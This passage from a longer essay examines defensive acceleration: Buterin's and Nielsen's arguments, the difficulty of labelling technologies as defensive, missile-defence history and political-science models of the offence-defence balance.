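His humbler example of email spam is more persuasive, because it is easy to follow how weak defence led to more central control. Spam is hard to defend against, and the need to block it has made it very difficult to run an independent email server, so most email now passes through a few large providers. The same pressure leads websites to demand logins and block people who hide their location.

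Buterin's historical claim rests on selected cases and a plausible mechanism. Establishing it as a causal rule would require comparing many societies before and after defence became easier, and separating out the effects of wealth, trade and earlier institutions. Much of the case for d/acc would still hold if the rule were false, because clean air prevents disease whatever the political system.

### Spreading technology on purpose

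In his December 2025 essay *Balance of Power*, Buterin went further and called for the deliberate diffusion of technology, so that its owners do not keep all the control. He also called for adversarial interoperability, which means making a product work with an existing one without permission from the existing product's maker. For example, an independent app might let people read posts from a social network in an order they choose, even if the company running the network objects.

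The castle problem gives Buterin a reason to want this, because technology can stay with whoever is ahead. He had already learned from working on Ethereum that power does not spread out automatically. More than 70 per cent of the network once depended on a single program, Prysm. Its share fell below 45 per cent only because people in the community worked to reduce it.

Diffusion may be much harder with advanced AI. Buterin explained in the interview that if several AI systems grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratios between them stay the same. If their growth rates also rise as they improve, even a small lead widens. For example, if each system's growth rate equals its current ability, and one starts at 1.1 and the other at 1.0, then after 0.9 units of time the first has reached 110 and the second 10. The leader began 10 per cent ahead and is now eleven times as capable. Real systems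 may not grow like this, but if they did, there would be little time to share the technology. Sharing it would also spread any dangerous uses, which makes good defences more important.

Nielsen doubts that openness returns much control to ordinary people. Anyone may legally modify an open-source browser, but only a tiny fraction of the world's population could in principle, and even fewer have the time and money. Everyone else uses what the toolmakers provide. Nielsen thinks highly capable AI could give back some control by making the changes for people, but expects only a limited benefit, because just specifying what you want takes considerable skill.

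Buterin has always wanted people to keep control over both AI and each other's weapons. In 2023 he favoured AI tools that work with a person step by step, such as drawing programs that take repeated corrections, and he hoped that brain-computer interfaces would eventually join people and machines closely. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer for 80,000 Hours, compared this to building an aeroplane around a bird, which would only slow the aeroplane down. Buterin replied that flight is easy to specify but intelligence depends heavily on social understanding, and that developers already train AI on what people have written and filmed. He conceded that competition might still displace people in the long run.

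By 2026 Buterin was talking about how people could lose control without being attacked. In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), a podcast conversation from May, he discussed "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that offer safety and coordination without taking away people's freedom. The conversation also covered the risks of relying too much on AI and the value of continuing to learn and think for oneself. This concern goes well beyond defence in the ordinary sense, because better security will not help someone who gives up making decisions for the sake of convenience.

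Buterin's latest argument is again about concentrated power. He objects to Plan C, a strategy in which AI companies that care about safety would get ahead of less trusted rivals and then push for a worldwide halt. He argues that this could put decisions about advanced AI in a few hands and make even the safety-minded companies distrust each other, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands*. He would rather build up defences in many places and widen access to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In an essay responding to the writer Scott Alexander, he also called for cryptographic checks and international oversight, as EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* reported on 5 December. His position is harder to defend if an open model turns out to help attackers more than defenders, because nobody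 can recall the copies.

### Why would anyone build it?

Nielsen admires d/acc for balancing aims that other movements treat as rivals. Buterin values both growth and safety, but he doesn't worship markets or treat safety as the only goal. Nielsen also likes that d/acc gives developers something to build, whereas much of the AI safety movement mainly tells them to stop. But Buterin appeals to developers' values, and safety remains a public good that markets undersupply. Nielsen asks which changes to markets would make safety profitable, and finds no clear answer in the 2023 essay. The makers of Covid vaccines, for instance, captured almost none of the value they created, and Nielsen believes the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit.

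Nielsen's further reservation is that d/acc offers no way to avoid discovering what he calls recipes for ruin, which are technologies that would be trivial to make and could destroy civilisation. If any exist, he thinks the only sensible protection may be not to discover them.

Buterin has since answered part of the question about markets by proposing new ways to fund public goods. But in *d/acc* he acknowledges that his own conditions make the problem harder. Many businesses earn money by controlling something customers need, and d/acc tries to remove such points of control. Some companies succeed with open-source products, but when Buterin surveyed the fields he cares about in January 2025, from vaccines to brain-computer interfaces, the leading projects in most of them were proprietary.

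## Can a technology be labelled defensive before it is built?

A funder who follows d/acc or differential technology development has to decide which inventions count as defensive, usually before anyone has built them. Nielsen doubts that anyone can do this reliably for many of the technologies that matter most. He has little trouble classifying existing products such as flame-retardant building materials. But the idea is meant to guide investment in new technologies according to their effects over decades, and he finds that thoughtful, well-informed people disagree about these, with some telling him that a technology is obviously defensive and others that the same technology is obviously offensive.

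This objection goes further than the Collingridge dilemma. In most of the disputed cases, people already know roughly what the technology would do, so building prototypes would do little to settle the dispute. They disagree because its effect on safety depends on who has it, what else the owner has and what rules the owner follows, and none of that appears in the design. A funder who guesses wrong speeds up the development of a dangerous technology.

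### What can flip the label?

A second-strike force is a set of nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and hit back, such as missiles on hidden submarines. It lets one country devastate another, but its purpose is to deter others from using nuclear weapons. According to Nielsen, whether it counts as defensive may depend on the owner's institutions, its doctrine on the use of force, its relations with other countries and how easily it could use the same weapons to strike first. The last factor is partly technical, since a missile accurate enough to destroy other missiles in their silos is useful for a first strike. Doctrine is harder to judge in advance, because a new government can change it.

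Brain–computer interfaces read signals from the brain or send signals into it, and whether they are defensive depends on who controls them. Supporters call them defensive because they might put people on a more equal footing with advanced AI, but they might also let a company, a government or a hacker influence what someone thinks. Nielsen would ask who owns the system, how secure it is, whether open-source versions exist and whether a single failure could affect everybody. Developers have not yet settled many of these points.

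Whether a vaccine is defensive depends on who can get it. A government that vaccinated only its own side and then spread the disease would be using the vaccine as part of a weapon. Nielsen mentions accounts of invaders who deliberately infected native peoples with smallpox, relying on their own immunity. He still thinks vaccines are clearly protective on balance, though he can imagine someone disputing this for a vaccine that a country develops as part of a biological weapons programme.

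Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate, for example by putting particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. It might limit global warming, but the climate scientist Alan Robock has warned that it could disrupt the Indian monsoon and threaten the food supply of much of the world's population. Bostrom (2019) objects only to forms that would let random individuals drastically change the climate on their own, so Nielsen slightly overstates his view by citing him as someone who considers geoengineering obviously offensive. The label then depends on who can act and whether the people affected have agreed. Even the rule about agreement is disputed. The Breakthrough Institute's *Geoengineering Justice* accepts that rich countries and rogue billionaires should first obtain the world's consent, but questions whether the same principles should bind developing countries.

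### How an early list has aged

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) lists superintelligence and surveillance among risk-reducing technologies, but such labels can drift. Nielsen, writing 22 years later, objects that superintelligence would make the danger from nanotechnology worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. Nobody built a superintelligence in those 22 years, so opinion shifted without any test of the technology itself. The label may change back, since Nielsen is coming to think it plausible that superintelligence will be essential for developing defences.

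In a note in *Existential Risks*, Bostrom conceded that dictators could use surveillance and recommended that citizens also be able to watch the agencies that watch them. He still thought surveillance well worth promoting. Many people disagree. He may be right, but their disagreement means that one expert's careful thought is not enough to produce a label that others will accept.

The same paper calls a development neutral if it helps attack and defence equally, but an advantage if it also comes from "countries we identify as responsible". A rival government would name different countries, so it could classify the same development differently.

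### The missile shield

Missile defence is the best historical test of the objection, because two governments argued for decades about whether it was defensive. At a 1967 summit, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences could provoke an arms race and even a first strike on the country that built them. According to Wikipedia's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, Kosygin rejected this reasoning.

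Five years later the two countries signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972). Its preamble gives McNamara's first reason, that limiting defences would help curb the race in offensive weapons. Each side could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around some of its missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area. The treaty banned any defence of a whole country, as well as interceptors based at sea, in the air or in space.

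A missile shield too weak to protect its owner from a full attack may still protect it from retaliation, which can alarm a rival. Suppose two countries have 1,000 nuclear warheads each, and one of them builds a shield that can stop 100. If its rival attacks first with everything, 900 warheads get through. But if the shield's owner attacks first and destroys 900 of the rival's warheads, the shield can stop the 100 that remain. The rival therefore has a reason to build more warheads, or to fire early in a crisis before it loses them.

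Ronald Reagan proposed a much larger shield in March 1983. In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, Reagan (1983) called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He conceded that defences paired with offensive weapons could look like part of an aggressive policy, but in the same speech he called for modernising America's strategic forces. Four days later the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, objected to that pairing and called the plan a bid to disarm the Soviet Union, according to *Excerpts From Soviet Statements on BMD*, an appendix to a report by the US Office of Technology Assessment. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, later complained that his country was being asked to rely on Washington's conscience.

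Soviet leaders had propaganda reasons to say such things, but Americans reasoned in the same way about Soviet defences, so the label for the same device depended on whose it was. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* quotes a 1983 American intelligence estimate that Soviet leaders would probably not have high confidence in their defences against a full attack, but would see considerable value in them against a weakened retaliation. The Heritage Foundation's *What If Moscow Has Its Own SDI?* warned that a Soviet shield would let Moscow strike first and limit the damage from America's reply.

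According to Podvig, who worked from Soviet documents, the Soviet leadership approved large research programmes on missile defence and anti-satellite weapons in July 1985. This was only partly a reaction to Reagan, since many of the projects dated from the 1970s and the defence industry saw a chance to get them funded. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the Soviet Union offered far-reaching concessions on offensive weapons, then withdrew them when the United States refused to limit its missile defence programme.

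Over the next year Soviet planners drew up cheaper countermeasures, including faster-burning rockets, decoys, and a missile with as many as ten separate second stages, which would present the shield with many targets early in the flight. The Soviet Union never deployed them, but the plans gave its leaders the confidence to stop insisting on limits to the shield. In December 1987 the two countries signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles. The United States never deployed Reagan's shield. Podvig concludes that the programme seriously complicated arms control and did not help to end the Cold War.

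The episode partly supports Nielsen's objection. A research programme with no working shield was enough to obstruct an agreement on offensive weapons, so the label had consequences before there was anything to test. But the runaway arms race that Andropov predicted did not follow, and nobody can know whether a working shield would have tempted its owner to strike first. Technical study also helped to calm the dispute, because Soviet experts became confident that they could defeat the shield, though they never came to see it as defensive.

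The United States left the 1972 treaty in 2002, and the argument has returned with Golden Dome, its planned new missile shield. Brookings' *The right dome for America* (2026) warns that Golden Dome could cause an arms race without providing the protection it promises. Lamb and Grego (2026) call it destabilizing in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, published three weeks after they called it infeasible in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (2026). Both criticisms can be true, because a rival has to plan for the chance that the shield will work. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) names two narrower aims, stopping a strike on the country's leadership and stopping rogue attacks. A shield built only for those tasks would threaten Russian or Chinese retaliation less than one meant to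 stop every attack, but Moscow and Beijing would have to trust that it would stay small.

A comment on the forum post *Beyond defensive technology* proposes calling a technology offensive if it encourages a pre-emptive strike and defensive if it makes retaliation possible. Under this test, missiles on submarines would usually count as defensive, and a large missile shield might count as offensive. The test is better than asking whether a device destroys things, but the answer still depends on what other weapons the owner has. Even a bunker can count as offensive, since the post points out that a country with better bunkers may be more willing to start a war.

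### Looking beyond the technology itself

In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) argue that, with some exceptions, AI systems are not intrinsically offensive or defensive. Software that recognises patterns, for example, can detect an intruder on a network or help an attacker avoid detection. Whether a system favours attackers or defenders depends on how people develop, deploy and control it, and the same system may favour attackers in one field and defenders in another. They propose a framework of six elements for studying these circumstances and apply it to AI that can both produce and detect disinformation.

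| Element | What it covers | In the disinformation example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw capability | How many subjects the system can handle, and how well | Medical expertise can make false health claims convincing, or help to spot them |
| Accessibility and control | Who can use the system, and how precisely they can direct it | A cheap public model lets almost anyone produce false stories |
| Adaptability | How easily people can modify the system or transfer its abilities | Attackers can remove its filters, and defenders can update their detectors |
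| Release and spread | How developers distribute the system, and where it can run | Developers can monitor use through their own servers, but not on downloaded copies |
| Safeguards | Built-in limits, monitoring and audits | An unusually large volume of output may reveal a campaign |
| Social and political context | International tensions and the strength of regulation | Foreign governments may target an election in an unstable country |

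A developer or funder can act on this by asking whether to release a language model for download or offer it through a monitored service, rather than whether the model is defensive. Corsi and colleagues contrast the early, restricted access to GPT-4 with the release of BLOOM, a language model that anyone could download. They also cite GPT-J, a small open model that somebody turned into WormGPT, a tool for cybercriminals.

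The technology still matters in this framework, because raw capability belongs to the system itself. Corsi and colleagues think attackers often have a natural advantage, since exploiting a weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. They have no way yet of weighing the six elements against each other, so where one row of the table points both ways, two reviewers could agree on every fact and still choose different labels. The framework is also limited by treating society as a single party. This suits disinformation fairly well, but the dispute over missile shields was about which side would become safer at the other's expense.

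Most of the rows are blank for a technology decades away, because nobody knows who will own it, how they will release it or which countries will be enemies by then. A reviewer can still use the framework to see what to watch for.

### Can funders label technologies well enough?

Supporters can reply that many cases are clear. Nielsen agrees that flame-retardant materials and aircraft safety are clear cases, and air filtration is at least as clear. The missile dispute suggests a quick test for such cases: imagine the technology in a rival's hands. Americans who welcomed an American shield feared a Soviet one. They would have had no reason to fear cleaner air in Moscow's schools, because filters work in much the same way for everyone and hardly anyone's security depends on other people catching diseases.

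However, a product that clearly defends against one danger may still be unsafe. Builders valued asbestos because it resists fire, but its fibres cause cancer. Nielsen lists it among the supposed miracle products that companies introduced with little oversight. The reply about clear cases therefore works well for products with a long record and a known purpose. It helps much less with a new material, and hardly at all with something like a brain–computer interface, where the answer to the question about rivals depends on designs that don't exist yet.

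Nielsen also recommends independent evaluations from diverse sources. Diversity matters because people tend to notice the dangers of other people's weapons. A panel of American engineers might have approved Reagan's missile shield, but a Soviet member would have objected. Reviewers from different countries and professions can identify facts that would change whether a technology counts as defensive, even when it is far from being built. They are less able to predict which of those facts will turn out to be true, and they may share the worries of their time, as many people did about nanotechnology in 2002. Nielsen suggests surveying past technologies that had surprising consequences, which might make reviewers more modest about their forecasts.

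Nielsen raises prediction markets, where people bet on future events, as a possibility without endorsing them. They might help with questions that can be settled within a few years, such as whether a new filter will pass a safety test. They work less well for questions that take decades. At 5 per cent interest, a contract certain to pay a dollar in thirty years is worth only about 23 cents today, so few people will tie up their money unless the market pays interest. *Existential Risks* notes that it would be foolish to bet on human extinction, since nobody could collect. A market would also have to isolate the effect of the technology. It could offer one contract on war if a country builds a shield and another on war if it doesn't, but countries that build shields may already be in more danger, and the prices would reflect that danger as well as the shield's effect.

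Labels can also be graded. A funder might think a technology 70 per cent likely to reduce risk and 30 per cent likely to increase it. If the possible increase is three times as large as the possible reduction, the expected effect is harmful (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2). A grade therefore has to include the size of each effect as well as its probability, and for distant technologies both are guesses.

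Regular review, which Nielsen also recommends, has a precedent in the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*. The two governments agreed to review it together every five years and set up a commission to discuss ambiguous cases and changes in the strategic situation. They classified equipment largely by how they used it. A missile counted as an interceptor if they had built and deployed it for that role, or had tested that type of missile in that role. They could build new early-warning radars only along the edge of their territory, facing outwards, where they would be less useful for guiding interceptors to protect the interior.

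Such rules can work for large equipment, because each side can see where the other has put a radar. They are much harder to apply to software or a laboratory method. Reviewing a technology's label also helps only while the decision can still be reversed. A funder who changes the label after five years can stop paying, but cannot take back a published discovery. Funding technologies that are decades away is therefore safer in stages, with a review of the label before each important publication or release.

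A funder can also label a technology defensive on a condition, and then help to meet that condition. If a vaccine is defensive only when everyone can get it, the funder can require an open licence and pay for factories in several countries. A funder can secure much less by contract with a missile shield, because the government that owns it can change its doctrine or build more missiles after the funding ends.

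## What is the offence–defence balance, and can inventions shift it?

Supporters of defensive acceleration often describe their goal as a "defence-dominant" world, in which attackers would expect to lose more than they gain. The phrase comes from the study of war, where political scientists have argued for about fifty years over whether states fight less when defending is easy. Their theory supports the case for some kinds of defensive technology much better than for others.

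### The security dilemma

Moscow's reaction to Reagan's missile shield is an example of the security dilemma. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) explains that no world government protects states from each other, so each has to protect itself, and many ways of doing this make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also cut off Germany's trade and isolate its colonies. When Germany built a strong fleet too, Britain thought it was meant for use against Britain. Such suspicion can grow even if neither side wants a war.

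Jervis argues that two things determine how severe the dilemma is. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage. This partly depends on how much a state must spend to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces that could attack it. Suppose a country adds 100 million dollars' worth of arms. If its rival can restore its safety for half as much, the rival spends 50 million, the first country responds with 25 million, and their combined spending levels off at about 200 million. If offsetting each dollar takes a dollar and a half, the responses are 150 million, then 225 million, and keep growing. The advantage also depends on whether it is better to strike first with the forces a country already has. If it is, a crisis can turn into a war that both sides would rather have avoided.

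The other condition is whether states can distinguish defensive weapons from offensive ones, which Jervis thinks matters more. An advantage for defence only eases the security dilemma, but a clear distinction almost abolishes it, because a state can then protect itself without alarming others. Jervis combines the two conditions into four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
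|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and act like aggressors. Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it | The dilemma exists, but states can often all be fairly safe. Most periods of history |
| **Weapons can be told apart** | Peaceful states need not alarm each other, but aggression can succeed. Nuclear powers that rely on submarines their enemies can find | Doubly stable. Europe before 1914, if its leaders had understood their weapons |

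European leaders before 1914 were wrong about their own weapons. Bismarck's quick victories had convinced them that attack had the advantage, so they expected a short war and hurried to mobilise first. But trenches and machine guns had given defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the generals had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. Between the wars, Britain and France expected defence to stay dominant, while Germany looked for a way round it. An invention can therefore shift the balance for years before anybody acts on it. A defence that attackers don't know about will not deter them, so its funders have a reason to test it in public.

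Nobody can defend a city against nuclear weapons, but a country that can retaliate after any attack is about as safe as it would be with a strong defence. Jervis noted that this safety was cheap, since deterring a direct attack cost the United States less than 1 per cent of its national product. The safety depends on keeping the retaliatory weapons hidden. In *Swords and Shields*, Kallenborn discusses the idea that networks of underwater sensors and drones could reveal every missile submarine, but thinks the reality would be more complicated, because an attacker would have to run a huge network and then strike all the submarines at once. If such a network did work, it would favour attack, even though it only detects submarines.

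States have also shifted the balance without inventing anything. Russia built its railways to a wider gauge than its neighbours', which made supplying an invasion harder in either direction. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States promised not to fortify its Pacific islands. This left Japan strong enough to defend its home waters but too weak to beat the American fleet far from them. The bargain lasted only while both governments were content with what they had. In 1941 Japan set out to take Malaya and the Dutch East Indies, and American bases in the Philippines stood in the way.

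Political scientists disagree about how much the balance affects the risk of war. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, argues that war is much more likely when conquest is easy. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a strong advantage, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. They do worse when attack has a strong advantage, and worst of all somewhere in between. If the model is right, a defensive invention that shifts the balance only part of the way towards defence could leave states worse off. The model covers only rival states, so it is little guide to defence against burglars or epidemics.

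### Measuring the balance

*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a defence costs $1 million and overcoming it costs $3 million, the balance is 3:1. A higher ratio is better for the defender. The paper treats the advantage of striking first as a separate matter.

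Glaser and Kaufmann were answering critics who said that scholars had never agreed on a definition of the balance and that nobody could measure it. They think the critics exaggerated the measurement problem. It is still serious, because a battle shows whether a particular army was big enough, while the balance is defined by the smallest army that would have been enough. Jervis had already met this problem in the Arab–Israeli war of 1973. New anti-tank missiles cost about 20,000 dollars each and could destroy tanks worth half a million, so analysts first concluded that defence was dominant again. Later analyses cast doubt on this, and Jervis declined to give a verdict.

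The ratio also depends on the attacker's aim. A small country may be able to hold half its territory cheaply but have too few forces to hold all of it. Raising the cost of a limited attack could then tempt an invader to try to conquer the whole country.

More recent work on drones gives conditional answers. Cogan and Panda, in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, apply four indicators from Glaser and Kaufmann to Taiwan and conclude that drones can help the island by increasing an invader's losses and disrupting its supplies. But Taiwan would have to buy them cheaply, keep producing them under pressure and change how its forces fight. Kallenborn points out that cheap drones can overwhelm air defences, but autonomy can also improve those defences. Defenders may gain more overall, because they know the ground and can arrange it to confuse an attacker's machines. Russia's robotic combat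 vehicle Uran-9 did badly in Syria, where it struggled to spot enemies more than about two kilometres away.

### Why one strong defence may not be enough

Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio assumes that everyone knows who will attack. Either of two rivals might attack, so each pair of countries has two ratios, one for each possible attacker. A 2026 essay critical of defensive acceleration illustrates the consequences with three imaginary countries, here called Plains, Mountain and Coast.

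To attack Mountain, Plains must spend 3 dollars for every dollar that Mountain spends on defence, so the balance is 3:1. Plains itself is exposed, and Mountain has built its forces for attack. When Mountain attacks, it needs only 1 dollar for every 6 that Plains spends on defence, a balance of 1:6. Multiplying the two gives what the essay, citing Glaser and Kaufmann, calls the compound balance:

3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2

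Both countries have a result below 1, which means that money goes further in attack than in defence. Plains needs 3 dollars to overcome a dollar of Mountain's defence but 6 dollars to withstand a dollar of Mountain's attack. Mountain is well defended, needing only about 33 cents to withstand a dollar of attack from Plains, but it needs even less, about 17 cents, to overcome a dollar of Plains' defence.

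The compound balance is not enough to predict war, because it leaves out what the countries want and how much money they have. With equal budgets, Mountain can easily hold off Plains and has no need to attack. Plains would lose whether it attacked or defended, so it might do better to look for an ally.

Plains now builds fortifications along its borders with both neighbours. Withstanding a dollar of Mountain's attack now costs Plains only a dollar, so that ratio improves to 1:1 and the compound balance to 3:1. But Coast has secretly stockpiled a highly contagious biological weapon, which it has never used because it fears the disease would spread back across the border to its own people. The fortifications that protect Plains from Mountain would also keep the disease inside Plains, so Coast has lost its main reason for restraint.

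The essay supposes that the compound balance between Plains and Coast falls to 1:50. It then estimates a balance for the whole system with a geometric mean, multiplying the two compound balances and taking the square root:

√(3 × 1/50) ≈ 0.24, or roughly 1:4

The essay itself proposes this averaging, as one possibility among several. Others are to give more weight to conflicts that would do more harm, or to watch for any single conflict that becomes too favourable to attack. The last approach seems better suited to catastrophes, because an average can hide them. For example, compound balances of 50:1 and 1:50 average out at 1:1, which looks safe even if the second conflict could kill millions. The calculation also leaves out the third pair, Mountain and Coast.

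The essay criticises what it calls "naive defensive acceleration", the belief that safety depends mainly on speeding up defensive technologies. It argues that peace comes more from statecraft than from invention, and that people worried about catastrophic risks neglect the political institutions that manage alliances and deal with threats. Plains, for example, could have allied with Coast. This objection is strong against walls and missile shields, but it applies less to most of the technologies Buterin favours. The wall backfires because it protects one country from a disease and leaves the others exposed, whereas cleaner indoor air or a vaccine available in all three countries would have made Coast's weapon less useful. The essay accepts that some defensive acceleration is very promising, especially in biology.

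### What happens when both sides spend more

A single ratio can mislead even when one side is clearly the attacker. A ratio of 3:1 suggests that if $3 million spent on attack just overcomes $1 million spent on defence, $6 million will just overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, show why this often fails. A wall along half a border achieves little because attackers go round it, but doubling the budget may extend it along the whole border. France's Maginot Line did not cover the border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap when it invaded in 1940.

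They model a search for software flaws in the same way. Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number is:

A × (N − D) / N

If there are ten flaws and each side finds one, the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws on average. If each side finds five, the average rises to 2.5, and if each finds all ten, the attacker has none because the defender has found them too. In the paper's model of an invasion, the attacker's prospects also improve and then worsen as both sides add troops. The defender spreads its troops evenly along a front with ten possible points of attack. The attacker concentrates as many troops as will fit at a few points, and needs twice the defender's strength there to break through. The table uses the paper's formulas and gives both sides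 equal resources.

| Resources on each side | Usable flaws, out of ten | Units that break through the front |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides gain resources, the attacker benefits at first because the defender still has many gaps to exploit, but the advantage shifts to the defender once it has filled them. The Normandy landings of 1944 illustrate the early stage. Allied deception forced Germany to spread its troops among many plausible landing places, while the Allies concentrated on five beaches. Sword Beach was already congested, so the Allies could hardly have landed many more troops at once. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that with far larger forces on both sides, Germany could have defended every likely beach more comfortably.

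The same formula shows what a head start for defenders might achieve. Suppose both sides can find four of the ten flaws, and a developer gives a better tool to defenders first. If defenders can then find eight while attackers still find four, the number of usable flaws falls from 2.4 to 0.8. When attackers get the tool too, it rises to 1.6, still below the original 2.4. But if both sides start at one flaw and the tool raises that to two, the number of usable flaws falls only from 0.9 to 0.8 during the head start, then rises to 1.6 once attackers have the tool. A weak tool can therefore leave defenders worse off once it spreads, even if they get it first.

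These results depend on some assumptions that favour defenders. One is that developers do not add new flaws faster than defenders find old ones. Another is that a flaw becomes harmless once the defender finds it, although in practice someone has to write a repair and users have to install it. A third assumption understates defenders' prospects. If both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which leaves fewer that only attackers know about.

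Some contests may never reach the stage at which defence wins. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its missile, about two missiles will hit when ten face ten interceptors, and about twenty will hit when a hundred face a hundred. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could fire enough interceptors to block every path, because the interceptors would start to get in each other's way. They think swarms of defensive drones might be able to block every path, because drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn.

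Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish three ways in which an invention can shift the balance. It can create a new form of conflict, as computers did. It can change what a given effort achieves, as the machine gun did. Or it can increase the effort both sides can put in, which is mainly how automated searches for flaws affect the balance. Whether such a tool favours attack or defence depends partly on how many flaws people have already found, which a funder cannot learn from the tool's design.

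### Has the balance changed much in the past?

Tabarrok argues in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* that history contains little evidence that new technologies often move the balance a long way. War deaths per head swung widely between 1400 and 2013 but show almost no long-run trend, although soldiers went from swords and horses to tanks and airstrikes. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, but hackers have neither disappeared nor taken over. American military spending on cybersecurity grew by about 4 per cent a year from 1980 to 2020, roughly in line with growth in the economy and in the share of it that is online. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold with no noticeable effect on biological attacks.

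Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that every attacker also has to defend. An invader must hold the land it takes, and a hacker needs secure computers. If attacking becomes easier, each side becomes both more dangerous and more vulnerable, so the balance of power between them may hardly change.

The data on war deaths are the weakest part of the case, because deaths depend on how often and how long states fight and how well they provide food and medical care, as well as on how easy attacking is. Nuclear weapons made defending a city practically impossible, which was a huge shift towards attack. But if Jervis is right about deterrence, they also made a deliberate attack on a nuclear power senseless, so war deaths might fall despite that shift. Cannon that broke castles and machine guns that protected trenches also changed how people fought without leaving a clear long-run trend in the death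 rate.

Global death totals hide other changes. A comment on *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, a reply to Tabarrok, mentions a war that killed about 4.5 per cent of Britain's population but made little difference to the world total. The commenter thinks the main change is that wars used to be local and happen at different times, but now involve much of the world at once. If so, the average could stay flat while the worst case became much worse.

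The record also has a selection problem. If a shift in the balance had wiped out humanity, nobody would be around to draw the graph, as a commenter on Tabarrok's essay points out. The record is therefore weak evidence about extinction, though it is some evidence about smaller disasters, which leave survivors to count them.

The spending figures could also mean that losses stayed tolerable because defenders worked much harder, since growth of 4 per cent a year for forty years multiplies a budget almost fivefold. Some of the money also went on attack. *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* explains such adjustment by comparing it with the oil market. If oil rises from 100 to 200 dollars a barrel, a plastics maker that can use 150 dollars' worth of vegetable oil instead will not pay the full increase. Defenders likewise switch to something else when one kind of attack gets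 cheaper. The essay gives the example of presidential assassinations. Nineteenth-century American presidents met crowds of strangers with little protection. Guns have improved enormously since then, and presidents now have armoured cars, searches and bodyguards.

A comment on that essay adds that defenders will adjust if they have enough time, intelligence and spare resources. Tabarrok's evidence suggests that they usually have had these, but they may not when a new danger spreads within months or when the first successful attack is a catastrophe. His argument is a good reason to doubt forecasts that each new technology will overwhelm its defenders, but not to stop funding defences, since that funding may be part of why the balance looks so stable.

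### Lone attackers, criminals and AI systems

The theory applies best to states that use new technologies against each other. Two countries building AI for their armed forces face a security dilemma of the kind Jervis describes, possibly a worse one. Jervis expected peaceful states to get some warning, because an aggressor normally needs time to build and deploy offensive weapons, and others can see them. Software is much harder to inspect than a fleet, and an army might quickly convert a defensive system to offensive use.

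Defending against criminals creates no security dilemma, as Jervis recognised, because everyone knows who the attacker is. If a household puts bars on its windows, only burglars have reason to be alarmed. There is therefore no need for a compound balance, but the cost and profit of an attack still matter. Suppose an extortion attempt costs a gang 5,000 dollars and has a 10 per cent chance of bringing in 100,000. The expected takings are 10,000 dollars, so the gang goes ahead. A defence that cuts the chance to 4 per cent reduces the expected takings to 4,000, so the attempt no longer pays, even though the defence sometimes fails. The gang may then try a poorly protected neighbour instead, which is a reason to fund defences that small firms and ordinary households can use.

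A lone attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible does not need the attack to be profitable, and retaliation does not deter someone who expects to die or stay hidden. Deterrence, which helps keep nuclear powers safe, is therefore mostly unavailable here. The cost ratio can also mislead. A balance of 1:100 would be hopeless against an equal rival, but a government can outspend one person by far more than a hundred to one. The absolute cost of the attack matters more. If attack and defence both became a thousand times cheaper, the ratio would stay the same, but an attack that used to cost 10 million dollars would cost 10,000, and vastly more people could attempt it. Tabarrok's figures, which mostly concern states and whole societies, might not show this change until somebody acted on it.

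The case for defensive acceleration is clearest against such attackers. Giving everyone filters and vaccines doesn't threaten any peaceful state, and defenders know which side they are on. Much of the theory's pessimism concerns rivals who might each attack first, so it applies less here.

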